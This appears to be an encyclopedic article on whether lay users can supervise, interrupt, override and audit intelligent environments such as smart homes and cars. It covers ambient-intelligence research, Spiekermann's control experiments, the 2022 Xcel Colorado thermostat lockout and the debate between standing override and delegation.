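# User control of intelligent environments: whether lay users can supervise, interrupt and override them

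## What an intelligent environment does and what controlling it involves

An intelligent environment is a physical space, such as a house, an office building or the inside of a car, in which networked sensors, software and devices act on their own to serve the people there. It can turn on the heating before anyone arrives, unlock the front door when a camera recognises a face, and set the lights to a level learned from past evenings. Most people who live and work in these spaces are lay users, meaning they have no training in the software. Researchers disagree about how much control lay users can keep. Some insist that the person must always be able to overrule the system, while others hold that lay users cannot fully oversee it and need experts to do so for them. Much of the disagreement depends on what "control" and "oversee" mean, since each word covers several different powers.

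### Terms and origins

Three overlapping names are in use. The oldest, ubiquitous computing, means many small computers spread through a place instead of one machine on a desk. Ambient intelligence adds software that recognises people and adapts to them. The philosopher Brey (2006), in *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence*, describes it as ubiquitous computing combined with interfaces that adapt to a particular user's patterns of behaviour (profiling) and to the situation (context awareness). *Into Ambient Intelligence* (Aarts and Encarnação, 2006) defines it more loosely as electronic environments that are sensitive and responsive to the presence of people.

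*Intelligent Environments* (Augusto, Callaghan and colleagues, 2013) defines an intelligent environment as a space in which many networked controllers each run one aspect, coordinated by software that programs itself and acts without waiting for a request. A thermostat that holds a room at the temperature set on its dial does not meet this definition, but heating does if it chooses the temperature itself, using motion sensors, phones and past behaviour, and shares its software with the lights and locks.

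Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, coined "ubiquitous computing" in 1988. In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), he foresaw hundreds of computers in a single room and counted thermostats, ovens and light switches among those already at work. Philips, the Dutch electronics company, proposed ambient intelligence in the late 1990s. The Information Society Technologies Advisory Group (ISTAG), which advised the European Commission on research policy, took up the idea in 1999 and then commissioned four stories of daily life in 2010. Thirty-five experts wrote the stories under a working group chaired by a Philips executive, and Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues (2001) compiled them in *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010*. One of the experts' conditions for public acceptance was that ambient intelligence should be "controllable by ordinary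 people", with the off switch within reach, because such technologies could easily take on an aspect of "them controlling us". There was also steady demand for a sort of volume control that would let people set how much access they had, on what issue and when. The worry about control therefore came from people within the project who wanted it to succeed, and they called for precautionary research to address it.

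Ambient intelligence became the key concept of the European Union's information technology programme for 2002 to 2006. The programme had a budget of 3.6 billion euros, according to *A social and technological view of Ambient Intelligence in Everyday Life* (Punie, 2003). After ten years of research, *Ambient Intelligence 2.0* rejected the early vision of people living at top speed and maximum productivity as no longer desirable.

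### One heating decision

In Brey's example, an intelligent home would turn the heating off when nobody is in, turn it on when someone returns, and set the temperature by inference. The case below is invented, but it follows the chain of components that Augusto and colleagues describe and adds a manufacturer's server.

A woman is working at home on a January afternoon. She has been at her desk since lunch and left her phone at a friend's house that morning. The living room is at 20 degrees.

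At three o'clock, the motion sensor in the hall has detected nothing for ninety minutes, the thermometer reads 20, and the phone reports a position six kilometres away. These readings travel over the home network to a hub, where software called middleware translates between devices from different makers and merges their data into one description of the flat. This is difficult, as Augusto and colleagues point out, because the software has to handle sensors that fail or send corrupt data in real time. In this case, all three readings are accurate.

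The software wrongly infers that the flat is empty because nothing is moving in the hall and the phone is far away. Everything it does after that follows the correct procedure.

The software then decides what to do in one of two ways. It may apply a trigger-action rule, an instruction of the form "if this happens, do that", such as "if nobody is home, set the heating to 16". Or it may use a learned model, a set of numbers fitted to data from the past few weeks, to calculate when she will probably be back and how far the temperature can drop in the meantime. Unlike the rule, the model contains no sentence that she could read.

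The hub passes the result to the manufacturer's server, which adds the weather forecast and sends back a schedule of 16 degrees for now and 20 again by half past five. A relay then switches the boiler off and the flat begins to cool.

The process runs in a loop. A few minutes later the hall is still quiet and the phone has not moved, so the software again infers that nobody is in. At a quarter past four the woman, by now cold, walks through the hall to make tea. The motion sensor fires and the heating comes back on. If the software learns from behaviour, it may also wrongly record that she came home early that day and use that record the following week.

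How much of this she could see, or do anything about, would vary from product to product. One plausible arrangement looks like this:

| Stage | What she could see | Where she could step in |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The devices, though seldom their readings | Unplug one, or fetch the phone |
| Hub and middleware | Usually nothing | Unplug the hub, which stops the lights and locks from working together too |
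| Inference | The word "Away", if the app displays it | Change it to "Home", if the app allows that |
| Rule | Its text | Edit or delete it |
| Learned model | At most a planned schedule | Reset it, or turn learning off |
| Manufacturer's server | Whether the connection is up | Cut the connection, if the heating runs without it |
| Boiler and radiators | Warm or cold metal | Dial, valve or boiler switch |

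She can access the chain most reliably at its two ends, where there are objects to touch, but the error arose in the middle.

### Five kinds of control

Supervising a system means following what it is doing well enough to notice when it goes wrong. Interrupting it means stopping an action under way. Overriding it means replacing its choice with one's own and having that choice last. Configuring it means changing its rules or settings in advance, and auditing it means examining its rules, code, data or records to find out how it behaves and why. A person can have any one of these powers over a system such as the heating without having the others.

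Suppose the woman notices the chill earlier, opens the app and changes "Away" to "Home". The boiler comes on, but twenty minutes later it goes off again because the hall is still quiet and her phone is still at her friend's. She has interrupted the system but has not overridden it. A "hold" button that kept the room at 20 degrees until she released it would let her override the system, even if she had no idea why the flat had gone cold. But the same thing would happen the next time she left her phone somewhere. To prevent that, she would have to configure the system, perhaps by telling it to ignore the phone, and this would work only if she had guessed the cause correctly.

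Checking the guess requires an audit, such as reading the hub's log. An engineer who did this a week later could explain what happened that afternoon, but it would be too late to change it. The woman's lodger might notice the mistake at once, because the wall display shows "Away, 16°" while she is sitting in the next room. He can therefore supervise the heating, but he has no password for the app and so cannot interrupt or override it.

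The off switch, the control that ISTAG's experts named first, would not have helped her, because the heating was already off. Stopping a system is a remedy only where doing nothing is safe. Crutzen (2006), in *Invisibility and the Meaning of Ambient Intelligence*, calls the on-off switch just one end of "a rich spectrum of intervention tools". Augusto and colleagues, who hold that the user commands and the computer obeys, list several such tools: users should be able to decline the system's advice, impose their preferences, undo its earlier decisions and disconnect it. These tools let users act on the system, but do not help them find out that action is needed or, afterwards, what went wrong.

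Full oversight in the strict sense means being able to supervise, interrupt, override and audit every part of a system at all times. Few people have this even over an ordinary gas boiler. Evidence that lay users lack full oversight therefore doesn't show that they can't stop or reverse a particular action. Similarly, a switch that users can reach isn't evidence that they can follow what the system is doing.

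### Why invisibility works against supervision

Weiser claimed that the most profound technologies are those that disappear. His example was the electric motor. The shop manual of a typical car showed 22 motors and 25 solenoids, the small electromagnets that operate parts such as door locks. He wrote that a driver who paid close attention might be able to tell when each motor ran, but there would be "no point to it". He wanted computers to disappear in the same way, so that people could use them without thinking and concentrate on something else. Advocates of proactive computing, in which machines act without waiting for a command, want much the same. This is reasonable, and even Crutzen, a critic of the field, grants that life would be unliveable if people had to decide about everything at each moment.

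But a person can supervise a system only if they can observe what it does, and this is harder with the heating software than with the wiper motor. A wiper motor carries out a command that the driver has just given, and when it fails the windscreen stays wet. The heating software chose the temperature without a command, by inferring where someone was, and a person at the desk cannot tell a wrong inference from a right one until the room gets cold. People who want to switch the computers off may also have trouble finding them. Weiser remarked that it might be impossible to find all the computers in a room, though he was thinking of the trouble of installing new software.

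Ducatel and colleagues asked for technology that is unobtrusive and often invisible, but also for an off switch within reach. One of their stories shows how unobtrusiveness can weaken the user's control. Dimitrios, an office worker, wears a device that answers his calls in an imitation of his voice and alerts him only to the urgent ones. He partly programmed it at the start and meant to update it from time to time, but he never did, and he has come to rely on it. While he drinks coffee with his colleagues, the device is talking to his wife and trying to put her off. Nothing goes badly wrong, but Dimitrios no longer uses his power to configure the device, and he is not supervising it.

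A device can disappear from its user's mind through habit. Punie distinguishes this mental disappearance from physical disappearance, in which engineers make a device too small to see or build it into a wall. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that the physical kind leads to the mental kind. He argues that people come to take a technology for granted, as they did the telephone and the television, by handling it and gradually getting it under control, and that devices they cannot perceive may instead "become uncontrollable". He bases this on an analogy with research on how households took up earlier technologies. He had no intelligent homes to test it on because, as he says, ambient intelligence was more a vision than a reality in 2003.

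Crutzen also describes what she calls methodical invisibility, meaning that users cannot see the assumptions designers build into a product before anyone uses it. In the heating case, the designers assumed that a quiet hall and a distant phone mean an empty flat. The woman could inspect every device she owns without finding that assumption. For the same reason, Crutzen doubts that an on-off switch can make hidden processes visible again. She argues that people who cannot perceive a process get too few prompts to question it.

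ISTAG said the technology should be nowhere in our consciousness "unless we need it". A display that lit up whenever something went wrong would meet that description, but it would not have lit up on the January afternoon, because the readings were all in order and the software had no sign of an error. The designer can have the system announce every inference, which makes the technology visible again, or leave the resident to discover wrong inferences from their effects.

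### Four questions of fact

Some of the dispute over who should hold control is about values, such as how much weight to give a person's say in their own home when it reduces comfort or safety. The rest depends on four questions that evidence can at least partly answer.

User control depends partly on time. Control latency is the interval between the start of a problem and the moment a person's intervention takes physical effect. A flat that cools over an hour leaves plenty of time to intervene, but a car or a gas leak may not. The question is how often people can act in the time available.

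Control also involves understanding, which covers whether lay users can predict what their devices will do and what kinds of error they make when they can't. The woman in the example could have read the words "if nobody is home" without knowing how the software determines that nobody is home.

Both are harder when the system changes over time. Punie notes that an ordinary computer command triggers the same action every time. Software that learns may respond differently to the same command from one month to the next. It is therefore unclear how long a resident's knowledge of such a system, or an expert's check of it, remains accurate.

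The last is personalisation, which adapts a system to one person using a stated profile or observed behaviour. If it reliably captured what people want, they would need to step in less often. It is uncertain whether it does, and in a shared home it is also unclear whose wishes should count. Punie reports that in early trials at HomeLab, a house that Philips fitted out to test such technology, a son objected to the software that scheduled the family's entertainment because it favoured his father's preferences.

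## The view that users must always be able to overrule the system

Some people hold that users should always be able to override the system, even if its decision was a good one or they can't say what was wrong with it. This view applies however well the software predicts what people want. With that power, the son at HomeLab could have kept his chosen programme on.

Augusto and colleagues put the user in command in the ninth and last principle of their manifesto. Two other principles can conflict with it. The sixth gives priority to the user's safety at all times, and the seventh calls for as much autonomous behaviour as safety allows. In explaining the principles, Augusto and colleagues do not say what should happen when a resident gives an unsafe order, such as silencing a gas alarm. They ask for a "delicate balance" and warn that people who get the wrong help, or too much of it, will soon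 tire of the system and switch it off.

A year later Jones, Hara and Augusto (2014), in *eFRIEND*, drew on the manifesto for an ethical framework that developers could apply while building a system. They adopted four of the nine principles: help that fits the person's needs, privacy, safety and user command, which they called "strict". They left out autonomous behaviour. They were also more precise about the override, saying that users should be able to take over individual parts of a system by making the software "back off certain tasks". In the heating example, the woman could then have run the boiler herself without disturbing the lights and locks. Jones and colleagues say that POSEIDON, a European project on technology for people with Down's syndrome, validated their method, but they report no results from it.

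### The case for a last word

Designers cannot foresee every situation in which their rules will apply. Bohn, Coroama and colleagues (2004), in *Social, Economic, and Ethical Implications of Ambient Intelligence and Ubiquitous Computing*, imagine a car whose doors stay shut when the driver stops in a no-parking zone. They grant that such cars might be desirable in a congested city, but point out that a driver bringing a badly injured person to hospital will stop right in front of it. They consider a manual override obviously necessary for such emergencies.

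The driver needs no technical knowledge to override the car, such as how it detects a no-parking zone, because she can see that her passenger is bleeding. Nova, in *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions*, gives a domestic example: a system calls the emergency services because a grandmother has not opened her fridge for two weeks, when she has gone to visit her grandson. He adds that many engineers he has talked to play down such exceptions. In both examples, the person knows something that the sensors did not record, and a better algorithm would not help without that fact. This is a strong argument for override because it applies even to software that is nearly always right, and because it requires so little of the user.

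Bohn and colleagues ask for the override only in emergencies, and that limit is hard to build into a car. If the software decides what counts as an emergency, it can refuse the driver, but leaving the decision to drivers lets anyone press the button to park illegally. The most workable version is probably a general override with a penalty for misuse, in which a button always opens the door and records that the driver pressed it, so that a court can decide later whether to fine her.

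Another argument concerns the people who write the rules. *Technology paternalism* (Spiekermann and Pallas, 2006) gave the problem its name. Paternalism ordinarily means restricting what people do for their own good. The paper's definition, as quoted by Nova, adds that machines act on their own and that their coded rules can make them "absolute" forces that nobody can overrule. When a person forbids something, others can try to reason with that person, or disobey and take the consequences. They can do neither with a coded rule unless someone has built in the possibility.

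Spiekermann and Pallas give the example of a car that beeps until the driver fastens the seat belt. This is mild, because the driver can put up with the noise and carry on driving. They also cite an alcohol lock that Saab presented as a concept to discourage drink-driving. A driver whose engine will not start has no comparable way to carry on. They say the real power in such cases would lie with the engineers, marketers and regulators who influence the design. An override therefore protects users against decisions made by people who are usually not there to hear their objections.

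Spiekermann and Pallas propose a general "right for the last word" as a remedy. People should normally be able to overrule a decision made by technology, and anyone who wants an exception should consider it very carefully. This presumption in favour of override is weaker than a demand for override in every case, and it would have little force without a legal duty on manufacturers. It doesn't require people to give up automation. Spiekermann and Pallas mention a proposed driver-assistance system that its engineers wanted to be capable of fully autonomous manoeuvres but explicitly open to being overruled.

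However, only some of what these systems do is paternalistic. A seat belt mainly protects the person wearing it, so a driver who ignores the warning mostly puts herself at risk. Alcohol locks and no-parking rules mainly protect other people, so the objection that "this is for me to decide" is much weaker against them, and supporters of override must rely on the argument from exceptions.

### What people say they want

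Surveys and interviews give the view some support. Jones and colleagues report that in Ball and Callaghan's 2011 survey about intelligent environments, keeping control, understood as the freedom to make one's own choices, emerged as a paramount concern. *User Control in Ubiquitous Computing*, by Spiekermann, cites a qualitative study in which Ringbauer and Hofvenschiöld found that a feeling of lost control was a main obstacle to accepting smart homes. It also cites Várhelyi's figures on devices that limit a car's speed. About 46 per cent of respondents favoured one that the driver could switch on and off, but about 35 per cent favoured one without an override that made speeding impossible for all cars.

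Direct questions about control invite people to say that they value it. Spiekermann used a less direct approach in an experiment. In November 2005 she put descriptions of four imagined products online: a fridge that orders food, a desk that adjusts its equipment, a car that keeps to the speed limit and a car that arranges its own repairs. Half the participants, chosen at random, read low-control versions, in which the machine acts and then informs the user. The others read high-control versions, in which it makes a suggestion and leaves the decision to the user. In the speed example, the low-control car slows down by itself, while the high-control car recommends braking. Participants then rated how much control they would have, how they felt about the product and whether they would use it.

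A German newspaper and a technology news site publicised the survey, and 3,675 people rated all four products. Most were well-educated men who had chosen to take part, so Spiekermann also had a marketing agency give the questionnaire on paper to 200 people who roughly matched the German population. The table gives the size of the difference between the two versions as a correlation coefficient, where values above 0.1 count as small and those above 0.3 as medium. "None" means the difference was not statistically significant.

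| Product | Control felt, online | Intention to use, online | Control felt, on paper | Intention to use, on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 0.08 | 0.05 | None | None |
| Desk | 0.05 | None | None | None |
| Speed limiter | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.34 | None |
| Car repairs | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

People noticed whether they or the product made the final decision, especially with the cars, but this had little effect on whether they intended to use the product. In the online sample, the differences in intention were all below the threshold for a small effect and reached significance largely because the sample was so big. Among the 200 people who answered on paper, who better represent the public, only the car that arranges its own repairs became significantly less attractive when the machine made the decision. Contrary to the usual account of worried laypeople, the paper group felt more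 in control of every product than the online enthusiasts did.

The experiment is also limited as evidence for a standing override because it compared machines that ask first with machines that act first. An override matters after the machine has acted, and Spiekermann did not test whether people responded differently when they could reverse a product's actions. Someone might happily let the fridge order milk without asking if she could cancel the order.

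In January 2007 Spiekermann questioned another 266 people, mostly under 29, about three of the products, this time describing only the versions that act by themselves. Those who felt more in control of a product also liked it more. For the fridge, the only product she asked about buying, feeling in control was also directly linked to willingness to buy. She concluded that people can imagine using services that take control away from them but are less willing to buy them. These findings are correlations, and she acknowledges that people who feel in control of most things may also like most things. Later researchers, also using correlational data, found that people who saw smart products as more paternalistic resisted them more. They attribute this to reactance, the tendency to push back when something restricts one's freedom to choose.

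Spiekermann's research on radio tags, the small chips that shops attach to goods, suggests that people prefer a simple, final act of control to a more powerful tool that they have to operate. She offered more than 500 participants ways to manage the chips after leaving the shop. One scheme kept the chips locked until their owner chose to let a reader communicate with them, which in principle gave people the most control, but more than 60 per cent chose to destroy the chips at the exit. This supports giving users the final say more than it supports giving them elaborate settings.

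People may also stop caring whether they can overrule the system. Spiekermann points out that pilots came to prefer automation once they were used to it, and that the debate over automatic car starters now looks antiquated. Defenders of override can answer that people may still need a control they rarely use. On the way to hospital, a driver who has not used the no-parking override for ten years needs it as much as anyone else.

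### The Colorado thermostats

The view faces a harder test when many people want to overrule a system at once and would harm one another by doing so. This happened in Colorado on 30 August 2022, when the electricity company Xcel Energy locked about 22,000 households out of their smart thermostats for several hours, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. Outdoor temperatures had climbed into the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32°C). Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home in Arvada and found a message that an "energy emergency" had locked the temperature, which stayed at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Other customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C).

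The customers who lost control of their thermostats all belonged to AC Rewards, a voluntary programme in which Xcel may adjust thermostats to reduce demand. They received a $100 credit for joining and $25 a year after that. Customers could override the adjustment in ordinary events, but Xcel locked the thermostats in an energy emergency, according to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022). Xcel had about 1.3 million customers in the state, so the lock affected less than 2% of them. KNSI's *22000 colorado xcel energy customers lose control of thermostat* (2022) reported that about 45,600 customers were enrolled in the programme nationwide.

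Emmett Romine, a vice president at Xcel, told Denver7 that an unexpected outage in Pueblo had coincided with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioners. It was the first time in the programme's six years that customers could not override their thermostats. He said the discomfort was brief and the help to the system considerable, and stressed that customers had chosen to take part and agreed to give up some control. Talarico said he had no idea Xcel could lock him out. To him, an emergency meant danger to life or limb, such as a massive wildfire. He said it felt wrong that they could not control the thermostat in their own house, even if this happened very rarely.

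Talarico could supervise the thermostat. He could see the temperature, he knew that someone else had set it, and the screen showed why, but none of this helped him cool the house. For the people sitting in the heat, an explanation was a poor substitute for control, although it is sometimes offered as one.

Xcel's case for the lock is stronger than it may seem, because an override that anyone could use freely might defeat the programme just when the grid needed it. If each air conditioner draws three kilowatts, the grid can easily absorb one household's override, but all 22,000 households overriding together would add 66 megawatts. During the hottest hours, every household has a reason to cool its own rooms and hope that the others hold back. Calma (2022), in *Xcel locked out customers smart thermostats colorado heatwave*, described the lock as an effort to keep demand from overwhelming the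 grid. If the grid had failed, people outside the programme could have lost their cooling too.

A supporter of override can answer that consent must be informed. A customer who knowingly agrees to a lock has exercised control in advance, like someone who gives a friend the car keys before an evening of drinking. Talarico complained that he had not known about the lock. On an enrolment page for AC Rewards, under the heading "Stay in control", GreaterGrid tells customers that they can opt out of adjustments "at any time" from a phone, a browser or the thermostat itself. The page is undated, so it may differ from what customers read before August 2022. But anyone who joined because of that promise would reasonably expect to be able to override an adjustment even on the hottest day of the year. The company can easily fix this by stating the exception beside the promise and asking customers to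 agree to it separately.

Another answer is to let users override the system but give them a financial reason not to. Under Google's agreement for Rush Hour Rewards, a similar programme in British Columbia, customers can overrule an adjustment by turning their Nest thermostat to another temperature, though they may lose their reward if they do. Whether this would have worked in Colorado depends on the size of the reward. Many people would give up 25 dollars to cool a house that had reached 88 degrees, so a utility in an emergency would have to offer much more or accept that it could not count on the reduction in electricity use.

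Spiekermann and Pallas left room for exceptions, and Xcel's lock arguably qualifies as one. It lasted hours, happened once in six years, applied to volunteers and served people beyond the household. It is unclear whether Xcel allowed exceptions to the lock itself. Heat that is unpleasant for most people can be dangerous for a baby or someone with heart disease, and Denver7's report mentions no way for such a household to get out of the lock. The hospital argument fully applies here, since a medical release used by a few hundred households would have had little effect on the grid. The Colorado case is a serious objection to a right of override that nobody may ever suspend or sell, but a much weaker objection to the presumption that Spiekermann and Pallas proposed.

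### Whose override counts

The ninth principle refers to "the user", but most homes have several. Augusto and colleagues recognise that people in the same space may have conflicting interests, and Jones and colleagues criticise earlier ethical frameworks for assuming a single main user. If one partner wants the living room at 18 degrees and the other wants 22, each can overrule both the software and the other partner. Only one of them can get the temperature they want for long, and a compromise of 20 degrees may suit neither.

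The location of a control often determines who can overrule the system, before anyone has considered who should. A wall dial lets anyone beside it make the final decision, including guests and children. An app gives that power to the account holder, who may be in another country. When the final command comes from a company's server, as it did in Colorado, the company decides. Google's agreement combines account-based control with control by hand. Only the holder of the utility account, with a Google or Nest account linked to the thermostat, can enrol the home, but a lodger with neither account can still turn the thermostat by hand unless someone has locked it.

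The person who agrees to the terms therefore agrees on behalf of everyone in the building. Denver7 says the house in Arvada is the home of Talarico's partner, but doesn't report which of them joined the programme. Even if his partner had read and accepted every condition, that would not count as Talarico's consent. The argument that customers chose to take part applies only to the people who signed up, though others were also hot that afternoon.

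Members of one household may also care about different devices. When the machine made the final decision in Spiekermann's experiment, women reacted more negatively than men to the fridge and the desk, and men reacted more negatively than women to the car that limited its own speed. Most of these differences were significant in the large online sample but not in the small paper one, and Spiekermann treats them as a tendency. If the tendency is real, letting one person configure everything is likely to automate decisions that someone else in the household wanted to make.

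When a home has a landlord or guests, it is less clear what entitles a person to override the system. A landlord owns the boiler and wants to keep the pipes from freezing, but the tenant lives in the room. It seems reasonable to let the landlord set a minimum temperature that protects the building and let the tenant control the temperature above that. A guest has no claim to reprogramme next week's heating, but has a good claim to switch off a camera in the bedroom and to open the front door by hand from inside. Ownership alone is a poor basis for deciding who can override the system. A former partner who still has the password can threaten the person living there by remotely changing the temperature, lights and locks.

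The difficulty is greatest where one person cares for another. Jones and colleagues divide users into three groups. Primary users are the people the system is meant to help, who may have complex health or social care needs. Secondary users are relatives, carers and professionals, and tertiary users belong to a wider range of services. Jones and colleagues say developers should identify and accommodate the preferences of all three groups, but give no rule for when these preferences conflict. Suppose a man with dementia wants to go out at two in the morning and his daughter has set the door to stay locked at night. The framework calls for both user command and safety, but user command would let the father out, if he is the user, while safety would keep the door locked.

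Carers also cannot simply speak for the people they look after. Jones and colleagues compare two studies of technology for older people. In one, Coughlin and colleagues found that service providers and policy advocates worried about round-the-clock monitoring. In the other, Van Hoof and colleagues found that older people did not feel watched and thought the benefits, such as putting off a move into an institution, outweighed their concerns. The studies dealt with privacy, but similar disagreements could arise over control. A relative may insist on an override that the older person does not want to use, or want a lock that the older person would never accept.

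At work, both the employer who buys the system and the employee who has to live with its decisions may count as its users. *Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces* (2007) applies the idea of technology paternalism to road maintenance and construction in Britain. Based on qualitative fieldwork, it suggests that paternalistic talk about health and safety is central to how such technologies gain legitimacy. An employer can then describe a worker's wish to overrule a machine as carelessness, even when the worker has seen something the sensors missed.

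Supporters of a standing override can concede most of this. They can still argue that people disagreed over thermostats long before these were networked, and that the right to overrule a machine is meant to keep the software, or the company behind it, from deciding for people, not to settle disputes between them. The partners who want 18 and 22 degrees would still have to reach an agreement with each other. This reply works less well for the father at the locked door, because his daughter set the lock and is asleep in another house. Somebody has to decide in advance whether he can open it, and either decision will let one person's override limit the other's.

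## The view that people gain control by delegating it

Checking and overruling a machine's decisions takes time, and a resident who did this for every lamp, lock and radiator would have little time for anything else. Some researchers therefore argue that people gain control by giving some of it away, because they can attend to the decisions they care about if machines make the small ones.

### Why nobody can approve everything

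In *Proactive Computing*, the computer scientist Tennenhouse (2000) based this argument on the number of processors being made. He expected manufacturers to ship more than eight billion that year, of which only about 150 million, or 2 per cent, would go into laptops, desktops and servers. Most of the rest would be built into other objects, where they would sense and change their surroundings without anyone at a keyboard. Yet most research still assumed that a person would give each command and wait for the result. In a 2003 talk, also called *Proactive Computing*, he said this model "will not scale" once networked computers outnumber people by a hundred or a thousand to one.

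His alternative was to put people "above the loop", where they set policy and supervise while the machines act on their own. Otherwise, as Brey summarises the argument, people would merely pass information between a computer and its environment, a job the computer could do without them.

Approving every decision that household devices make could take hours a day. Weiser and Brown (1996), in *The Coming Age of Calm Technology*, said it was easy to find 40 microprocessors in a middle-class American home, in things like alarm clocks, remote controls and toys. Suppose a home has 40 connected devices that each make 20 decisions a day, and the resident has to approve every one. The resident would get 800 requests, or one every 72 seconds over sixteen waking hours. At ten seconds each, they would take about 2 hours 13 minutes. With a thousand devices, the same assumptions give more than 55 hours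 of approvals a day.

These figures are only illustrative, and no sensible designer would ask residents to approve each decision separately. One instruction, such as "keep the bedrooms at 18 degrees at night", can replace hundreds of approvals. But a resident who gives that instruction has delegated the individual decisions, which is what Tennenhouse recommends. The calculation is not an argument against letting residents overrule the system, because overruling takes time only when someone does it.

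Delegation also takes time when the machines make mistakes. If noticing and correcting a mistake takes a minute, 133 corrections take as long as the 800 approvals, so the household saves time as long as fewer than one decision in six is wrong. Many devices could probably meet that standard. However, this calculation leaves out the harm mistakes do, and leaving the front door unlocked once could matter more than the time saved in a year.

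Want, Pering and Tennenhouse (2003), in *Comparing autonomic and proactive computing*, describe attention as an increasingly scarce resource. They want systems that are "human-supervised", meaning that the user stays out of the way until a critical decision needs guidance. They consider it impractical to automate everything because that would take artificial intelligence that they did not expect soon. This reason for keeping a person involved gets weaker as the software improves, so anyone who wants people to remain in charge needs a reason that does not depend on the software's limits.

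There is also a limit to how much one person can supervise. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) takes the idea of span of control, the number of workers one manager can effectively manage, and applies it to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The paper considers it crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. A resident who is busy cooking dinner can presumably oversee fewer agents than an expert can.

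### Calm technology

A supervisor who isn't watching needs some way of noticing trouble. Four years before Tennenhouse's article, Weiser and Brown had suggested one, which they called calm technology. It uses the periphery of attention, meaning the things people are attuned to without attending to them. A driver thinks about the road, not the engine, but notices an unusual engine noise at once. They argued that by bringing something from the periphery to the centre of attention, "we take control of it".

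They admired office windows that look onto a corridor. Someone at a desk can see colleagues leaving for lunch and ignore them, whereas in an open-plan office a person hovering nearby demands a response. They concluded that the individual, not the environment, must be in charge of what moves to the centre of attention. They also liked a long string hanging in a hallway that made computer network traffic visible and audible from nearby offices.

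This differs from the arrangement that Want and colleagues describe, in which the software has to detect that a decision is critical before it requests help. The driver in the engine example hears the noise even if the car has diagnosed nothing. Because the noise is a by-product of the machinery, it can reveal faults that the designer never thought of. Software makes no such noise when it draws a wrong conclusion, so a designer has to create the signal. The string is probably a better model for this than a warning light, because it shows activity all the time and lets people judge for themselves what is unusual.

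People can only do that if they know what is usual. Punie points out that people become familiar with a technology by handling it. A resident whose devices have always worked out of sight therefore has nothing to compare with.

Weiser did not want computers to be obedient servants, and Parsons, in *The Mundane Computer*, quotes his complaint that a computer one has to talk to and give commands to is "too much the center of attention". Rogers (2006), in *Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing*, nevertheless compared the effortless life in his stories to that of Victorian aristocrats, whose servants stayed out of sight. She asked whether people would become worse at learning, remembering and thinking for themselves if they left these things to their surroundings. She called for a shift "from proactive computing to proactive people", with technology that involves people more in what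 they do. One of her examples is a television from an IBM project that turned itself on when someone made eye contact with it. She points out that this might be very annoying for someone who was reading and happened to stare into space.

Rogers raises the loss of skill as a question, not a finding. If it does happen, it undermines the case for delegation, because people who can no longer do a task can't take it back. The loss matters less for some tasks, such as programming a video recorder, which few people would mind forgetting how to do.

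### What people gain and lose

Brey lists three ways ambient intelligence can give people control. It can let them operate objects with less effort, as when a stereo starts playing at a snap of the fingers. It can help them deal with their surroundings more successfully by giving them detailed, personalized information about those surroundings. It can also do what they want without their having to do anything.

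Users delegate only when the environment acts without being asked. A user who snaps her fingers is still giving an order, and a user with better information still makes the decision. The view that people gain control by delegating it therefore depends on whether having their wishes met amounts to control. On its own it does not, since a gardener who wants rain and gets it has not controlled the weather.

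Against these gains, Brey sets four kinds of loss:

- The object acts against the user's wishes because it has misread her or the situation.
- It does what she wants in the end, but only after she has corrected it, negotiated with it or tried to outsmart it. She may also feel pressure not to contradict a device that claims to know her.
- Its profile of her includes other people's interests, such as those of a company that wants to sell her something.
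- Other people use the data it collects to watch her and gain power over her.

Better engineering could reduce the misreadings and the arguments with the device, but a device that serves a seller or a snooper may be working as its makers intended. In one of Brey's scenarios, a bathroom mirror tells a man called George that he looks tired and offers him eight days in Hawaii for $900 if he approves within ten minutes. George might enjoy the holiday, but he cannot tell whether the mirror suggested it because he needs a rest or because the travel company wanted a customer. The offer also takes up attention that delegating was meant to save.

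The consultancy Accenture went further with what it called silent commerce, in which objects make purchases automatically. In its example, a Barbie doll checks its wardrobe and orders new clothes from the manufacturer with a child's pocket money, though the owner "might not know it".

Brey says a system would add control without taking any away only if it were right about its users' needs nearly all the time, let them easily correct what it does, and kept third parties out. He thinks this unlikely, partly because he doubts machines can infer needs that well. He accepts that designers could in principle build a system to serve only its user, but expects commercial interests to prevent it.

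### Verbeek's objection to standing outside

Brey's account treats a device's influence on a person as a threat to that person's control. Verbeek (2009), in *Ambient Intelligence and Persuasive Technology*, argues that people never make decisions free of such influence. Speed bumps help determine how fast people drive, but so do powerful cars and wide roads, which tempt them to go faster, so technology influences even a driver without an automatic speed limiter. Drawing on Michel Foucault, Verbeek defines freedom as the ability to develop a relation to these influences, rather than as their absence. On this account, a person can have control while remaining part of the system.

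Verbeek's example is a trial in the Dutch city of Tilburg of a system that kept cars to the local speed limit. The system eventually won a lot of praise, though one might have expected strong resistance. Drivers developed a quieter style that they enjoyed, and most found it comfortable not to have the option of hectic driving. Verbeek says they gave up some supposed autonomy and gained a form of freedom.

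This is modest evidence, because Verbeek reports the trial second-hand and without figures, and drivers may have got used to something they couldn't change. The trial does suggest that people can be glad to lose an option, but being glad doesn't give them control over the loss.

The argument is more useful as a requirement on designers. Verbeek says that people need to understand how specifically a technology shapes their intentions and behaviour before they can take responsibility for how they use it. He also says that these technologies often work without people noticing, so many of them do not provide that insight. Even insight may not be enough. A driver can ignore a display of her fuel consumption, but if her car will not go above 50 kilometres an hour, she cannot override the limit, just as Talarico could not override his locked thermostat in Colorado.

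### When delegation counts as control

A manager who gives a task to an assistant stays in control if she sets the goal, finds out when something goes wrong and can take the task back. The same conditions can be applied when the task goes to a machine. Tomašev and colleagues likewise treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work, which requires clear boundaries and intent. They warn that tasks whose results are hard to verify need either a highly trusted delegate or resource-intensive oversight, and that tasks with irreversible effects need stricter safeguards.

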